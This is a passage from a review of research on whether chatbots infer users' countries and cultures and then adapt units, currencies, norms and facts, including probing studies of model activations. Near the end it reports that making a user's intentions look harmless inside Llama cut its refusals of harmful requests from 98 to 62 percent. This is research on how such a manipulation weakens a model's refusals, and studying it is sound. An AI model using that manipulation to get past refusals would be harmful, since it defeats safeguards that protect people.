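In the results so far, the models answered immediately. When Miao and colleagues let them reason in writing before answering (*chain of thought*), the models chose units more accurately. Accuracy improved further when the prompt told the models to reason first about the user's background, conclude with "This user is from [country]" or "unknown", and then answer the question. With this instruction, the models chose units at least as accurately as they recognised users' backgrounds.

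A simple explanation is that a language model writes one piece of text at a time, and everything it has already written influences what comes next. Once it has written "This user is from France", it is in much the same position as if the user had said so, and most of these models handle that case well.

The instruction helped larger models more. With it, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had only a small gap after one cue and almost none after two. The largest Qwen and Gemma models, with about 30 billion parameters each, did nearly as well, while the smaller ones still had a clear gap.

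The researchers also searched the models' reasoning for an explicit link between country and unit, such as "the user is from China, so the unit should be km/h". They found one in 97 percent of responses from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and 71 percent of those from the 8-billion-parameter version. The figure was 93 percent for the largest Gemma and 3 percent for the smallest. The search looked for words such as "so" and "since", and it missed some reasoning that didn't use them. When the researchers read ten of the larger Qwen's responses that had just missed being counted, they found that nine made the link implicitly.

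All these comparisons between model sizes were made with models that had been told to consider the user's background, so they don't show whether larger models adapt better without being told to.

### Defaults that do not fit together

The null version shows a model's defaults. When asked for the user's country, the models most often replied that it was unknown. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen declined to guess, but the 32-billion one named the United States 94 percent of the time. Even so, it mostly used metric units, as the other models did, rather than the Fahrenheit and feet that its guess would imply. But the models almost always gave prices in dollars.

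The prompt required an answer in the form "The user is from [nation]", so the 94 percent may only show that the larger Qwen was more likely to fill in the blank. Still, the defaults of an American user, metric units and dollars together match no one in the dataset, which suggests that they come from separate habits rather than from a picture of a typical user.

These preferences may come from how often each unit appears in the text that models learn from. Miao and colleagues searched a very large collection of web text and found "USD" 113 million times, about twice as often as all the other currencies in their test combined, which fits the preference for dollars. Frequency explains the other preferences less well. Metric units made up about 60 percent of the mentions for distance and temperature, but imperial units made up about 70 percent for speed, where models still preferred metric.

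The subject of the question also affects which units a model uses. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven open models for facts without specifying a unit. The models always gave distances between German, Russian, Chinese or Japanese cities in kilometres, but gave 73 percent of distances between American cities in miles. They priced food by the kilogram or the pound, whichever the country in question used. For GDP per person, they used dollars 80 percent of the time and the local currency 17 percent.

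So a default can depend on the subject of the question. This makes CAPRI's results harder to interpret, because a picture of a tractor or a room might suggest a unit by itself. The researchers removed pictures with visible text or strong cultural signals, but they attribute the models' high starting scores partly to guessing from the picture. CAPRI also doesn't cover cases where the subject and the user's background suggest different units, as when someone in France asks how far Boston is from New York.

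Bui and colleagues also found that answers in an unusual unit tend to be less accurate. They scored each model by how close its numbers were to the true values, with 100 for a perfect match. For food prices in countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 when asked for the price per kilogram and 29 when asked for the price per pound. Reasoning in writing largely fixed this for the biggest models but made their answers longer. A model that switches to a user's own currency may therefore give a less accurate price estimate, and CAPRI's scoring would not detect the error.

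### "Evening" and "some"

The second part of CAPRI tests whether cues affect how models use words whose meaning varies between cultures. Given a picture of a clock, a model had to choose between "morning", "noon", "afternoon", "evening" and "night". Given a picture of a quantity, such as eggs in a basket, it chose between "few", "some", "half", "most" and "almost all".

Since there is no correct answer, Miao and colleagues measured how often the answers differ. Their *inter-culture divergence* is the average over all 45 pairs of countries:

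D = (1/45) Σ P(y_B ≠ y_B′)

Here y_B is the model's answer when the cues suggest background B, and y_B′ is its answer to the same conversation with cues for another background. If a model called 6 pm "evening" for every user, the divergence D would be zero for that time. Divergence generally rose with more cues, and it rose further when the prompt included an instruction to reason about the user's background first.

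A second measure is the share of answers that differ from those in the neutral conversation when the researchers add a country's cues, or "I am from" and the country's name. The researchers read a low score as a sign that the model's default is already close to that culture. On this reading, Qwen's default is closest to China, where its developer Alibaba is based, and furthest from the United States.

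The evidence for this is thin. Each score is based on 132 conversations and has a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points. When users stated their country, the larger Qwen changed two of its 132 answers for China and five for the United States. It also changed two for Israel, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen shares a country's outlook. If developers passed on the habits of their own country, we would also expect the two Google models to be closest to the United States, but neither was. Miao and colleagues describe the figures for individual countries as trends rather than rankings.

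With implicit cues, Gemini changed 14 of its 132 answers for Brazilian users, the most for any country. When the users said they were from Brazil, it changed only 8, the fewest for any country. In one conversation, Gemini described a basket as containing "some" eggs. It changed this to "half" when the user was called Lucas and mentioned samba, but went back to "some" when the user instead said "I am from Brazil".

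The researchers suggest that the implicit cues also fit other Latin American countries and may have confused the model. This is possible, but the difference between 14 and 8 could easily be chance, and it's hard to see why any Latin American would be more likely to call a basket of eggs "half".

A simpler explanation is that almost any change in wording can change the model's answer when two options are about equally likely. Some of Gemini's other answers suggest this. In a set of ten clock pictures, adding the first cue changed "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. If the changes reflected culture, the Indian and American answers should not have changed in the same way. This part of CAPRI has no control, such as swapping one name for another from the same country, so it shows that cues change some answers but gives little reason to think the changes reflect how people in those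 countries speak.

### Objections to the main result

The recognition scores show that models can infer a user's background when asked, but the paper's title makes the stronger claim that they infer it and fail to apply it. The researchers tested recognition and adaptation with separate prompts, so a model that names France in reply to the recognition prompt may not have inferred the user's country at all when answering the adaptation prompt. To find out whether it had, researchers would have to look at the model's activations while it answers.

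The models fell short even though the prompt for the picture question specified that the answer should be "customized to the user's preference and cultural background". Ordinary users give no such instruction, so the gap in everyday use could well be wider.

In another respect the test was harsher than everyday use, because the models had to give a single unit. Without this restriction, a chatbot can answer "40 °C (104 °F)" and not have to infer anything about the user.

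The conversations were also all in English, which may make models more likely to answer in dollars. To test this, Miao and colleagues translated the 63 conversations about prices into French, Korean and Portuguese and gave them to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. The model recognised the user's country easily, even from the language alone. The gap between recognition and adaptation became much smaller but didn't disappear. The model still answered in dollars 29 percent of the time when given only the translated question, and 5 percent when the conversation also contained two cues.

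So part of the gap in CAPRI comes from testing French and Korean users in English. The gap is still relevant because many people use chatbots in English as a second language. The preference for American answers also isn't confined to English. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) found it in a test covering 12 languages.

The most serious limitation is the choice of models. The only closed model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google designed for speed and low cost, and the largest open models had about 30 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have published CAPRI results for the strongest commercial models. These often reason before they answer, which helped in this test, so they may well do better.

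The closest evidence on stronger models concerns personal preferences rather than culture. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), versions of GPT-5 succeeded 40 to 55 percent of the time at tailoring their answers to preferences that users had only hinted at in earlier conversations. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) is a broader test that includes recommendations and tasks carried out on a user's behalf. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 53.7 percent, just ahead of GPT-5.5.

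These scores show that strong models still have trouble tailoring their answers to a user. They don't show whether the models missed the hints or recognised them without using them, a distinction CAPRI was built to make. Inferring a taste from scattered remarks is also harder than inferring France from a mention of Fnac, so we can't tell from these scores how well the models would handle units and currencies.

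### Taboos and social norms

If models often fail to use what they can recall, the same should happen in areas other than units. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. In China, for example, a green hat implies that a man's wife is unfaithful, so it makes a poor gift. To check that models knew this, the researchers asked them whether one can give a green hat to a Chinese man. They then used "cultural traps", harmless-looking questions that invite the model to go along with breaking a taboo. Such a question might ask for help choosing gift wrap for the hat.

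When asked questions in English, GPT-4o-mini recognised a taboo but broke it in 68 percent of cases, and recognised and respected it in 27 percent. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 63 and 29 percent.

Together, these figures imply that GPT-4o-mini recognised about 95 percent of the taboos. That seems too high, because it answered only 76 percent of the individual yes-or-no questions correctly, and some of those answers will have been lucky guesses. But it also failed 71 percent of the traps. If both rates apply to the same taboos, then for at least 47 percent of them it answered the question correctly but failed the trap, so a large gap between recognition and use remains even with the lower figure.

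Neither size nor reasoning helped as much here as in CAPRI. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 87 percent of the traps, while Qwen3-8B, a far less capable model, failed 76 percent without its reasoning mode and 69 percent with it. The likely reason is that nothing in a trap question tells the model to think about culture, whereas CAPRI's most successful prompt did so explicitly.

Training made a bigger difference. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers that respected taboos and on questions based on an international survey of values. The share of taboos that the model both recognised and respected rose from 29 to 75 percent. Training on the taboo answers alone made the model oversensitive, and it got fewer of the yes-or-no questions right.

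*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for everyday social norms, such as whether a host should open a present in front of the guest. The prompts covered 9,261 situations from 75 countries and named the country, so the models didn't have to infer it. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B picked the locally appropriate behaviour from two options in 76, 84 and 87 percent of cases, but when they gave advice in their own words, it matched the local norm in only 58, 63 and 75 percent.

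This gap is less convincing than it looks, because random guessing gets half of all two-way choices right. If each model either recognised the right answer or guessed evenly, scores of 76, 84 and 87 percent would mean that the models recognised about 51, 67 and 75 percent of the answers, which is close to how often their free-form advice was right. The assumption is crude, since models don't guess evenly, but most of the difference could still come from the format of the test.

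A second experiment in the same study is better evidence that a model can have the right information and not use it. The researchers named the country but added a false claim about it, such as that people in Indonesia open presents immediately. The share of advice that matched the real norm fell to 18 percent for Llama, 16 percent for Gemma and 43 percent for Qwen.

Arif and colleagues tested whether Llama and Gemma no longer had the right answer or had it but didn't use it. In 400 of the situations, they blocked the parts of each model that write the answer from drawing on the words of the false claim, and left the rest of the prompt available. Llama's share of correct advice rose from 18 to 58 percent and Gemma's from 14 to 67 percent, almost exactly the same as when the prompt contained no false claim.

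## The language of the question as a cue

Language is the one cue a user can't leave out of a message, and it is also one of the strongest. Most people who write to a chatbot in Korean grew up in South Korea or in a Korean family, and a question in Hebrew probably comes from someone with ties to Israel.

Even so, the language often doesn't show which country's facts the user needs. Mor-Lan and colleagues count 29 countries where French is an official language, and "What is the emergency number?" has different answers in many of them. A caller in France can dial 112, while a caller in Quebec needs 911. Like the word "lakh", a language is better evidence of where people grew up than of where they live now.

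### A test with the country left out

Mor-Lan and colleagues built a test called LocQA from 44 questions of this kind, such as "What is the legal drinking age?" and "When does the fiscal year start?" Annotators translated them into 12 languages and recorded the right answers for 49 locales. Each locale pairs a country with one of its languages, so Canada appears under both English and French. The researchers asked 32 models the questions without further instructions. The newest models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025.

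To measure how strongly models favour American answers, the researchers could not simply count them, because some are also right elsewhere. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia as well as in the United States. They therefore defined *global bias* as a difference:

global bias = observed share of US answers − expected share

The observed share is the proportion of questions whose response contains the US answer. The expected share is the fraction of the language's locales where the US answer is correct, averaged over all the questions.

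Suppose that only France, Canada and Switzerland speak French, and that the test has four questions. The model's answers here are invented.

| Question | US answer | Where it is also right | Model's answer | Contains US answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | 911 | Canada (1/3) | "112 in Europe, 911 in Canada" | Yes |
| Phone country code | +1 | Canada (1/3) | "+33" | No |
| Drinking age | 21 | Nowhere (0) | "18 in France, 21 in the US" | Yes |
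| Shape of a stop sign | Octagon | Everywhere (1) | "An octagon" | Yes |

The observed share is 3/4, or 0.75. The expected share is (1/3 + 1/3 + 0 + 1)/4, or about 0.42, so the global bias is 0.33.

The subtraction works well for the stop sign, which adds equally to both shares, but less well for the emergency number. That answer is correct and doesn't mention the United States, yet it adds a full point to the observed count and only a third of a point to the expected one. A model that listed the correct answers for all three countries every time would also score 0.33. Spanish is the extreme case, because the United States is one of its 20 locales in LocQA, so a complete list would always include the American answer. Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese avoid the problem, since each has only one locale in the test.

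Across the models and the 11 languages other than English, an average of 50 percent of responses contained the US answer, compared with an expected 26 percent. The global bias score ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. However, 18 percent of responses contained no recognisable answer, and models that gave fewer concrete answers tended to score lower, so a low score doesn't always mean good localization.

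Mor-Lan and colleagues divided the American answers into several types:

- *Intrusion*, in 17.5 percent of responses, adds the US answer to a correct local one. Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, one model gave the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan.
- *Selection*, in 8.7 percent, picks the option that matches the US when several are valid for the language. An example is answering "911" in Spanish, which is right in Mexico but not in Spain.
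- *Erasure*, in 6.5 percent, replaces the local answer with the American one. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gave the date of the US Constitution.

Explicit comparisons with the United States made up another 1.4 percent, and the remaining matches were coincidences.

The bias also depended on the subject. It was largest for questions about the state and country, where the US answer appeared 41 percent of the time against an expected 10 percent. For law it was only 0.05, but this doesn't show that chatbots are reliable on foreign law, because the category had just three questions. Two of them, about jaywalking and pepper spray, can be answered with little more than a yes or no, so the American answer is often right for other countries too.

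### Large countries and small ones

When several countries shared a language, the models favoured some over others. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared how often each country's answers appeared in the output with how often they would appear if the model treated all the countries equally. In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina were overrepresented, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador were underrepresented. In French, France was overrepresented, while Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were underrepresented.

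The researchers attribute this largely to population. Countries with ten times as many speakers scored about 0.19 higher on average, where 1 means equal treatment. But population, measured on a logarithmic scale, explains only 41 percent of the variation in scores. The Congo has far more French speakers than Belgium or Switzerland but still scores poorly, which suggests that the amount of text written about a country matters too.

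The translation rules may also have contributed. When a phrase differed between dialects and no version was more official, translators used the one from the most populous relevant country. Any regional hints left in the wording therefore tended to suggest a large country.

It is also debatable whether favouring large countries is a mistake. If a model has to give one answer in Spanish and has no other information about the user, Mexico is a much better guess than Honduras because it has the higher prior probability. This measure counts equal treatment of countries as neutral, so a model that guessed as well as possible would look biased. Hondurans would still get the wrong answer almost every time the two countries differ.

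### What instruction tuning changes

Developers train a *base model* to continue text, then use *instruction tuning* to turn it into an assistant that answers requests. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen base models with their tuned versions. For a fair comparison, they gave both versions three worked examples of questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as 2 + 2.

The tuned models were more biased towards the United States than the base models, but they treated countries that share a language more evenly. The proposed explanation is that tuning for helpfulness leads models to list more answers. A base model asked for the emergency number in Spanish might give only Spain's, while a tuned one might give the numbers for Spain, Mexico and the United States.

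Across the pairs of models, the increase in the number of answers correlated almost perfectly with the rise in US bias (r = 0.95), which looks like strong evidence for the first half of this explanation. But some of that correlation is arithmetic, since a longer list is more likely to contain any particular answer, including the American one. Counting how often tuned models also add another country's answer, such as the German one, would show whether tuning favors the United States in particular. The increase in answers correlated more weakly with more even treatment of countries (r = 0.47), and that correlation could be due to chance.

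### Bias or a reasonable hedge?

Whether an extra American answer is a fault depends on who might be asking. In the Korean reply about phone codes, it takes a reader in Seoul a few extra seconds to read, but it is useful to a Korean speaker in Los Angeles. The United States has one of the largest Korean-speaking communities outside Korea, so it is a sensible choice if a model is going to add one foreign country to an answer in Korean.

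That defence is weaker for Indonesian, since many more Indonesians abroad live in Malaysia than in the United States. If models were hedging according to where a language's speakers live, the countries they add should change with the language. Mor-Lan and colleagues argue that the models instead repeatedly use the United States as a reference point, but their measure tracks only American answers, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

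Selection is ambiguous too, because a model that answers "911" in Spanish may be giving Mexico's emergency number. Only erasure is clearly an error, and it affects about one response in fifteen. So the 50 percent average makes the problem look considerably worse than it is for a user who wants the local answer and can ignore an extra one.

A second experiment is harder to explain as hedging, because the researchers stated the locale, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?", so the model had no reason to consider other countries. Among models with more than 70 percent accuracy, the better ones tended to give the American answer in a larger *share* of their errors. A larger share can still mean fewer such errors overall. For example, a model that is wrong 30 percent of the time and gives the American answer in a fifth of those cases makes this error on 6 percent of questions, while a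 model that is wrong 5 percent of the time and gives it in two fifths of those cases makes it on 2 percent.

### Legal questions in English and Chinese

The American default is much weaker in a study of legal and administrative questions. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts in both English and Chinese, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek. An annotator read all 2,520 responses and recorded which country's system each one mainly described.

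With no added instructions, the four American models described the Chinese system in 43 percent of their answers to Chinese prompts and the US system in less than 1 percent. When prompted in English, they described the US system in 29 percent of their answers. Most of their other answers were general or covered several countries.

The three Chinese models' answers also depended on the language of the prompt. The models described China's system in 62 percent of answers to Chinese prompts but only 8 percent of answers to English ones, where they described the US system twice as often as China's. The language of the prompt therefore affected the answers more than where the developer was based.

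These results are compatible with LocQA because the two studies classify answers differently. If an answer in Chinese explains China's rules and then mentions America's, LocQA counts it as containing the US answer, but Wang and Suresh would not classify it as American. Together, the studies suggest that models answering in languages other than English often add information about the United States but seldom replace local information with it, at least in Chinese.

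Inferring a user's country from their language can also be a mistake. Someone in San Francisco who asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance may be told the rules in China. The risk grows when an operator wants short answers. When Wang and Suresh instructed the models to give only one answer, 74.5 percent of English responses described the US system and 53.3 percent of Chinese responses described China's. The prompts were bare topics rather than the questions people normally ask, so these percentages don't estimate how often real users get the wrong country's law.

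### The explicit–implicit localization gap

When a model gives the American answer, it may not have learned the local one, or it may have learned it but not used it. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, illustrate the second case with pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange", but it answered "green" when they asked about pumpkins in Japan.

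They tested this more widely with Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, using two-option questions in which one option was always American. One question might ask whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". They varied the language and whether the user stated a country, which gives four combinations:

| | No country stated | "I live in Russia" |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | No cue to Russia | Statement only |
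| Question in Russian | Language only | Language and statement |

The *explicit–implicit localization gap* is a model's accuracy when a prompt in English says where the user lives, minus its accuracy when the language of the question is the only cue. If a model chose the Russian option 90 percent of the time when told in English that the user lived in Russia, and 60 percent when asked in Russian, the gap would be 30 percentage points.

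The gap was more than 10 points for most models, and larger models had smaller gaps. For Gemma 2, it was 35 points in the 9-billion-parameter version and 22 in the 27-billion-parameter version. For Llama 3.1, it was 37 points at 8 billion parameters and 20 at 70 billion. All seven models are from 2024, so the gaps may differ in size for current systems.

Because the measure changes both the language and the statement, a model that reads a language badly will have a large gap even if it would adapt well to a culture it recognised. The 8-billion-parameter Aya had the largest gap, 68 points, in Bengali. Bengali isn't among the 23 languages that Aya's developer trained its models of that size on, so the model may not have understood the questions.

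Favouring America doesn't fully explain the gap, either. Gemma 2 9B chose the American option for only 60 percent of questions in English, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, but for 90 percent when the user claimed to live in the United States. GPT-4o often declined to answer when the user hadn't stated a country, including on 64 percent of the questions about cities, which is reasonable when the question is about "here".

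Veselovsky and colleagues found that a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish, a currency or a city, made the gap much smaller for every model and language, even without a full statement of where the user lives. This seems to conflict with the finding of Miao and colleagues that models often choose the wrong unit even after two good cues, but the test formats may explain the difference. Veselovsky and colleagues gave the model two options, so the word "rouble" can make "Sergey" look like the better match without the model inferring anything about the user. In the test by Miao and colleagues, the model had to produce the right unit itself. It did better when they translated the conversations into the user's language.

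Stating the country can make creative writing more uniform and more stereotypical. Veselovsky and colleagues gave models 24 prompts for short stories and collected 30 stories for each, with and without a stated country. They measured the stories' similarity on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. For Gemma 2 9B, average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 when the prompt stated the country. The rise for GPT-4o, from 0.317 to 0.324, was within the margin of error. A language model used as a judge also rated the stories with a stated country as more stereotypical.

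### Steering a model towards a culture

To get local answers without this cost, Veselovsky and colleagues tried changing the model's activations instead of the prompt. They took the average activations for prompts that included a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" and subtracted the average for prompts without it. The difference is a *steering vector*, which represents the typical effect of that sentence inside the model. They then added the vector while the model was writing its answer:

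h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the activations at one layer (one stage of the model's computation), v is the steering vector, and α sets its strength. The next table gives the percentage of Gemma 2 9B's answers that were local in the 2025 preprint.

| Type of question | Language only | Language and steering | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43 | 80 | 100 |
| First names | 61 | 74 | 91 |
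| Questions written by OpenAI's o1 | 56 | 61 | 79 |
| CulturalBench, an existing benchmark | 75 | 77 | 86 |

Steering worked well for names and cities but made little difference to the more varied questions in the last two rows. Stating the country worked better for all four types. In stories, however, steering kept most of the variety. Averaged over five languages, the similarity was 0.33 with language only, 0.34 with steering and 0.37 with the country stated. The judge also rated the steered stories as less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture than those with a stated country.

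The vectors carried over between tasks and languages. A vector computed only from questions about names raised the share of local answers to questions about cities from 43 to 67 percent. Vectors computed from English prompts also worked in other languages.

Veselovsky and colleagues then looked for a universal vector that would move a model towards whatever culture the question's language suggests. For each country, they averaged the other countries' vectors and applied the result to questions in that country's language. The share of local answers rose from 55 to 69 percent for Russia, but only from 60 to 64 percent for France.

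Two results suggest that the vector does more than steer the model away from the American option, which was normally the wrong one. The improvement was similar when the options came from several different cultures. For questions in English, the vector made the model choose the American option more often, raising its share from 60 to 66 percent. The effect is modest, but it suggests that part of what the model does when told a country is the same for every country.

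### Values follow language less predictably

Asking in a local language generally moves answers about facts, such as names and phone codes, in the expected direction. Results for values and styles of thinking are much less consistent. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared prompts in English with prompts in the user's native language, with the same country stated in both. In the native language, Claude's answers became more collectivist, giving the group more weight relative to the individual, while Gemini's became less collectivist.

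*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) tested whether prompts in Chinese and English produce the styles of thinking that psychologists associate with speakers of each language. Some small differences matched those found in people, but on other tasks the expected difference was absent or reversed.

Even naming a country doesn't reliably make a model's answers reflect that country's values. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models Hofstede's questionnaire on work-related values and compared their answers with results from six countries. With no country specified, five models were closest to the United States. When told to answer as a French person, all eight were still closer to the United States than to France. Given the criticisms of Hofstede's framework, this is weak evidence about French culture, but it shows that a model can respond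 to a country's name without moving towards that country's survey results.

### Common and rare languages

Models read some languages much better than others, which affects how useful a local language is as a cue. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models on general exam questions and questions about local culture. They asked each question in English and in the local language, covering 13 languages besides English. The prompts for the cultural questions named the country, so the study measures how well models retrieve local knowledge, not whether they infer where the user is from.

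To compare questions of different difficulty, the researchers used a standard model from educational testing:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability in a given language and b is the difficulty of the question. The function σ turns the difference between them into a probability, which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. The next table converts the results into the chance that the model correctly answers, in the local language, a question it would get right 75 percent of the time in English.

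| Languages, from fewest resources to most | General question | Question about local culture |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | 47% | 70% |
| Bengali, Greek | 54% | 70% |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | 58% | 74% |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | 64% | 79% |

On general questions, models did worse in every local language than in English, especially in languages with little text to learn from. On cultural questions the gap was much smaller, and in the group of languages with the most text, models did better on average in the local language than in English. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models access local knowledge better in the local language, but that their weak skills in that language often hide this. The best commercial models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most cultural questions better in the local language.

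Translation could also explain the result. The general questions come from a benchmark written in English, and the cultural ones from local exams and benchmarks that the researchers translated into English. Each set was therefore original in one language and translated in the other. If translation makes questions slightly harder, or if models saw some of the originals in training, the local language would seem to have an advantage on cultural questions even if it didn't give models better access to knowledge. Native speakers removed poor translations, which reduces the first problem but not the second.

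Asking in the local language doesn't help if the model lacks the cultural knowledge. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested eight models on the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria. Six of them showed poor cultural knowledge in English and did not do significantly better or worse in Igbo. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed more knowledge in Igbo. Five models wrote significantly worse in Igbo than in English.

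Which language works better can also depend on how much people have written about the subject in each language. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on mythology. English worked clearly better for Greek and Egyptian myths, which have a large scholarly literature in English, while the native languages worked slightly better for Chinese and Finnish myths.

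Many languages, and many countries that share a language, haven't been tested for defaults. LocQA leaves out Russian, Bengali, Urdu, Swahili and Arabic, which is official in more than 20 countries. Its Portuguese questions cover Brazil and Portugal but not Angola, where most people speak Portuguese at home, and its English questions leave out India and Nigeria. Veselovsky and colleagues tested Bengali but treated it as the language of Bangladesh, although tens of millions of Indians speak it too.

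Dialects have received even less attention. An Argentine who writes "vos" instead of "tú" for "you", or a Swiss who writes "septante" instead of "soixante-dix" for seventy, gives a model a way to narrow down the country. LocQA's translators generally used standard forms, so its results don't show whether models would use such cues.

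## Whether models hold an internal picture of the user's background

A chatbot that gives a French user a price in dollars may have failed to infer the user's country or failed to use it. To tell which, researchers examine the model's activations, where they can test three separate claims about a background:

- It is *readable* if a probe can recover it from the activations.
- It is *about the user* if the model represents it as the user's own, and not as a property of the topic or of somebody else.
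- It is *used* if the representation changes the answer.

Suppose a user asks, "My neighbour from Lagos is coming to dinner. What should I cook?" A probe could almost certainly detect "Nigeria" in the model's activations, and the model may well use that information to suggest jollof rice. But a model that interprets the message correctly shouldn't represent the user as Nigerian.

### A dashboard and a word count

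In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. They used synthetic conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users with attributes the researchers had chosen. A dashboard used the probes to show users the model's apparent picture of them and let them change it.

The researchers used two sets of probes. The reading probes worked on activations recorded after a prompt that asked the model about the user. The control probes, used to steer the model, worked on activations from the end of the user's message. Both sets were right more than 90 percent of the time, which looked like good evidence that the model had an internal picture of its user.

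Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how much of this accuracy the text alone could explain. Garg trained a simple classifier on the same conversations, using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters.

| Percent correct | Always the largest group | Word and letter counts | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Gender | 50 | 92 | 94 | 91 |
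| Education | 33 | 97 | 96 | 93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 33 | 96 | 97 | 95 |

The counts did about as well as the reading probes and slightly better than the control probes. To put such comparisons on one scale, Garg divides the probe's lead over the simple classifier by the largest lead it could have had:

U = (probe − counts) / (1 − counts)

For gender, this is roughly 0.02/0.08, or a quarter. But when the counts already score 92 percent or more, a difference of one or two points changes U a lot, so Garg relies on the raw scores here.

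The counts succeeded partly because of the writing style of the model that played the user. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent.

Garg's result is compatible with Llama-2-Chat having a picture of the user. The role-played users had been told to reveal their attributes, so probe scores would have been high whether the model had inferred those attributes or only kept track of the users' words. The scores support the claim that the attributes can be read from the model's activations, but not that the model represents them as facts about the user.

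### From direct statements to names

One way to address this objection is to train a probe on one kind of cue and test it on another, because a classifier that has only learned certain words will fail when the words change. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) did this with four open models in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*. They trained probes on messages in which users stated their gender, their race (Black or White) and whether they were rich or poor, then tested the probes on messages that gave only a name or an occupation.

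For Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter French model, the probe for race separated surnames common among Black Americans from those common among White Americans with a score of 0.984. This score is the probability that the probe ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other, so guessing would give 0.5. A classifier that counted words in sentences like "I'm White" could not have learned anything about surnames, so the model itself must have linked the names to race.

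Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tried to separate the user's attributes from other people's. Every training message with a stated attribute mentioned someone who differed from the user, such as a poor user's rich neighbour. The probes still worked on deliberately confusing sentences, including "I'm poor, but my rich neighbor thinks I'm wealthy". This is good evidence that the representation of stated attributes is about the user. The evidence is weaker for names, because "Jamal" may trigger the same associations whether it is the user's name or someone else's. Testing the probes on "my neighbour's name is Jamal" would help to settle this.

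One of their experiments comes close to testing cultural background. They asked the models to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, and added the direction for race to the activations while the models answered. As they increased its strength, the guesses moved from one country to the other. The researchers acknowledge that the guess is a stereotype, since many Black people have French parents. The experiment shows that the representation of race can affect what a model outputs about a user's origins, but in an ordinary chat the signal might be too weak to change the answer.

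### Real conversations

People seldom introduce themselves to a chatbot by race and income. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, therefore looked for the model's picture of the user in existing conversations, and compared it with the model's own guesses instead of the truth about the user. They did this for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 13 attributes, one of which was the user's continent:

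1. Show the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user.
2. Compress the activations from the end of the conversation into 128 numbers.
3. Insert those numbers into a second copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation.
4. Adjust the compression and the insertion until the second copy gives answers as close as possible to the first copy's.

In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on explicit cues scored 0.99 (macro F1) on other messages with explicit cues but only 0.43 on the collected conversations. Probes trained on the collected conversations scored about 0.7 on both. High scores on messages like "I'm a woman" are therefore a poor guide to how well probes work on ordinary chats. The collected conversations weren't entirely ordinary either, because slightly more than half were prompts designed to make a model misbehave.

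A score of 0.7 is also much better than Neplenbroek and colleagues got from probes on real conversations, but the two studies measured different things. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to predict who the users really were, while Holmov and colleagues tried to predict what the model would guess, which is easier because the guess depends only on the conversation and the model.

The guesses may be very uncertain. The multiple-choice question about continents listed six and had no "unknown" option, so the model had to favour one even when the user had asked only about Python code. When Holmov and colleagues averaged the 128 numbers over the collection, the typical user was male, European and on a middle income, but the probes gave these attributes low confidence. This average isn't quite a default, because it reflects the conversations in the collection as well as the model.

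The researchers tested whether the models use the 128 numbers by altering those numbers to suggest a different user. In Llama, this changed 78 percent of the multiple-choice answers about the altered attribute, compared with 13 percent for a random change of the same size. It also changed 37 percent of the answers about other attributes, so the intervention was far from precise. Success on these questions is unsurprising because the researchers had trained the method on the same kinds of questions.

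A better test used a task outside the training. When the researchers made a user's intentions look harmless, Llama refused 62 percent of the same harmful requests, down from 98 percent. This supports all three claims in the case of user intent, but it is only indirect evidence that a model's guess about a user's continent affects its advice.

### English messages, Russian replies

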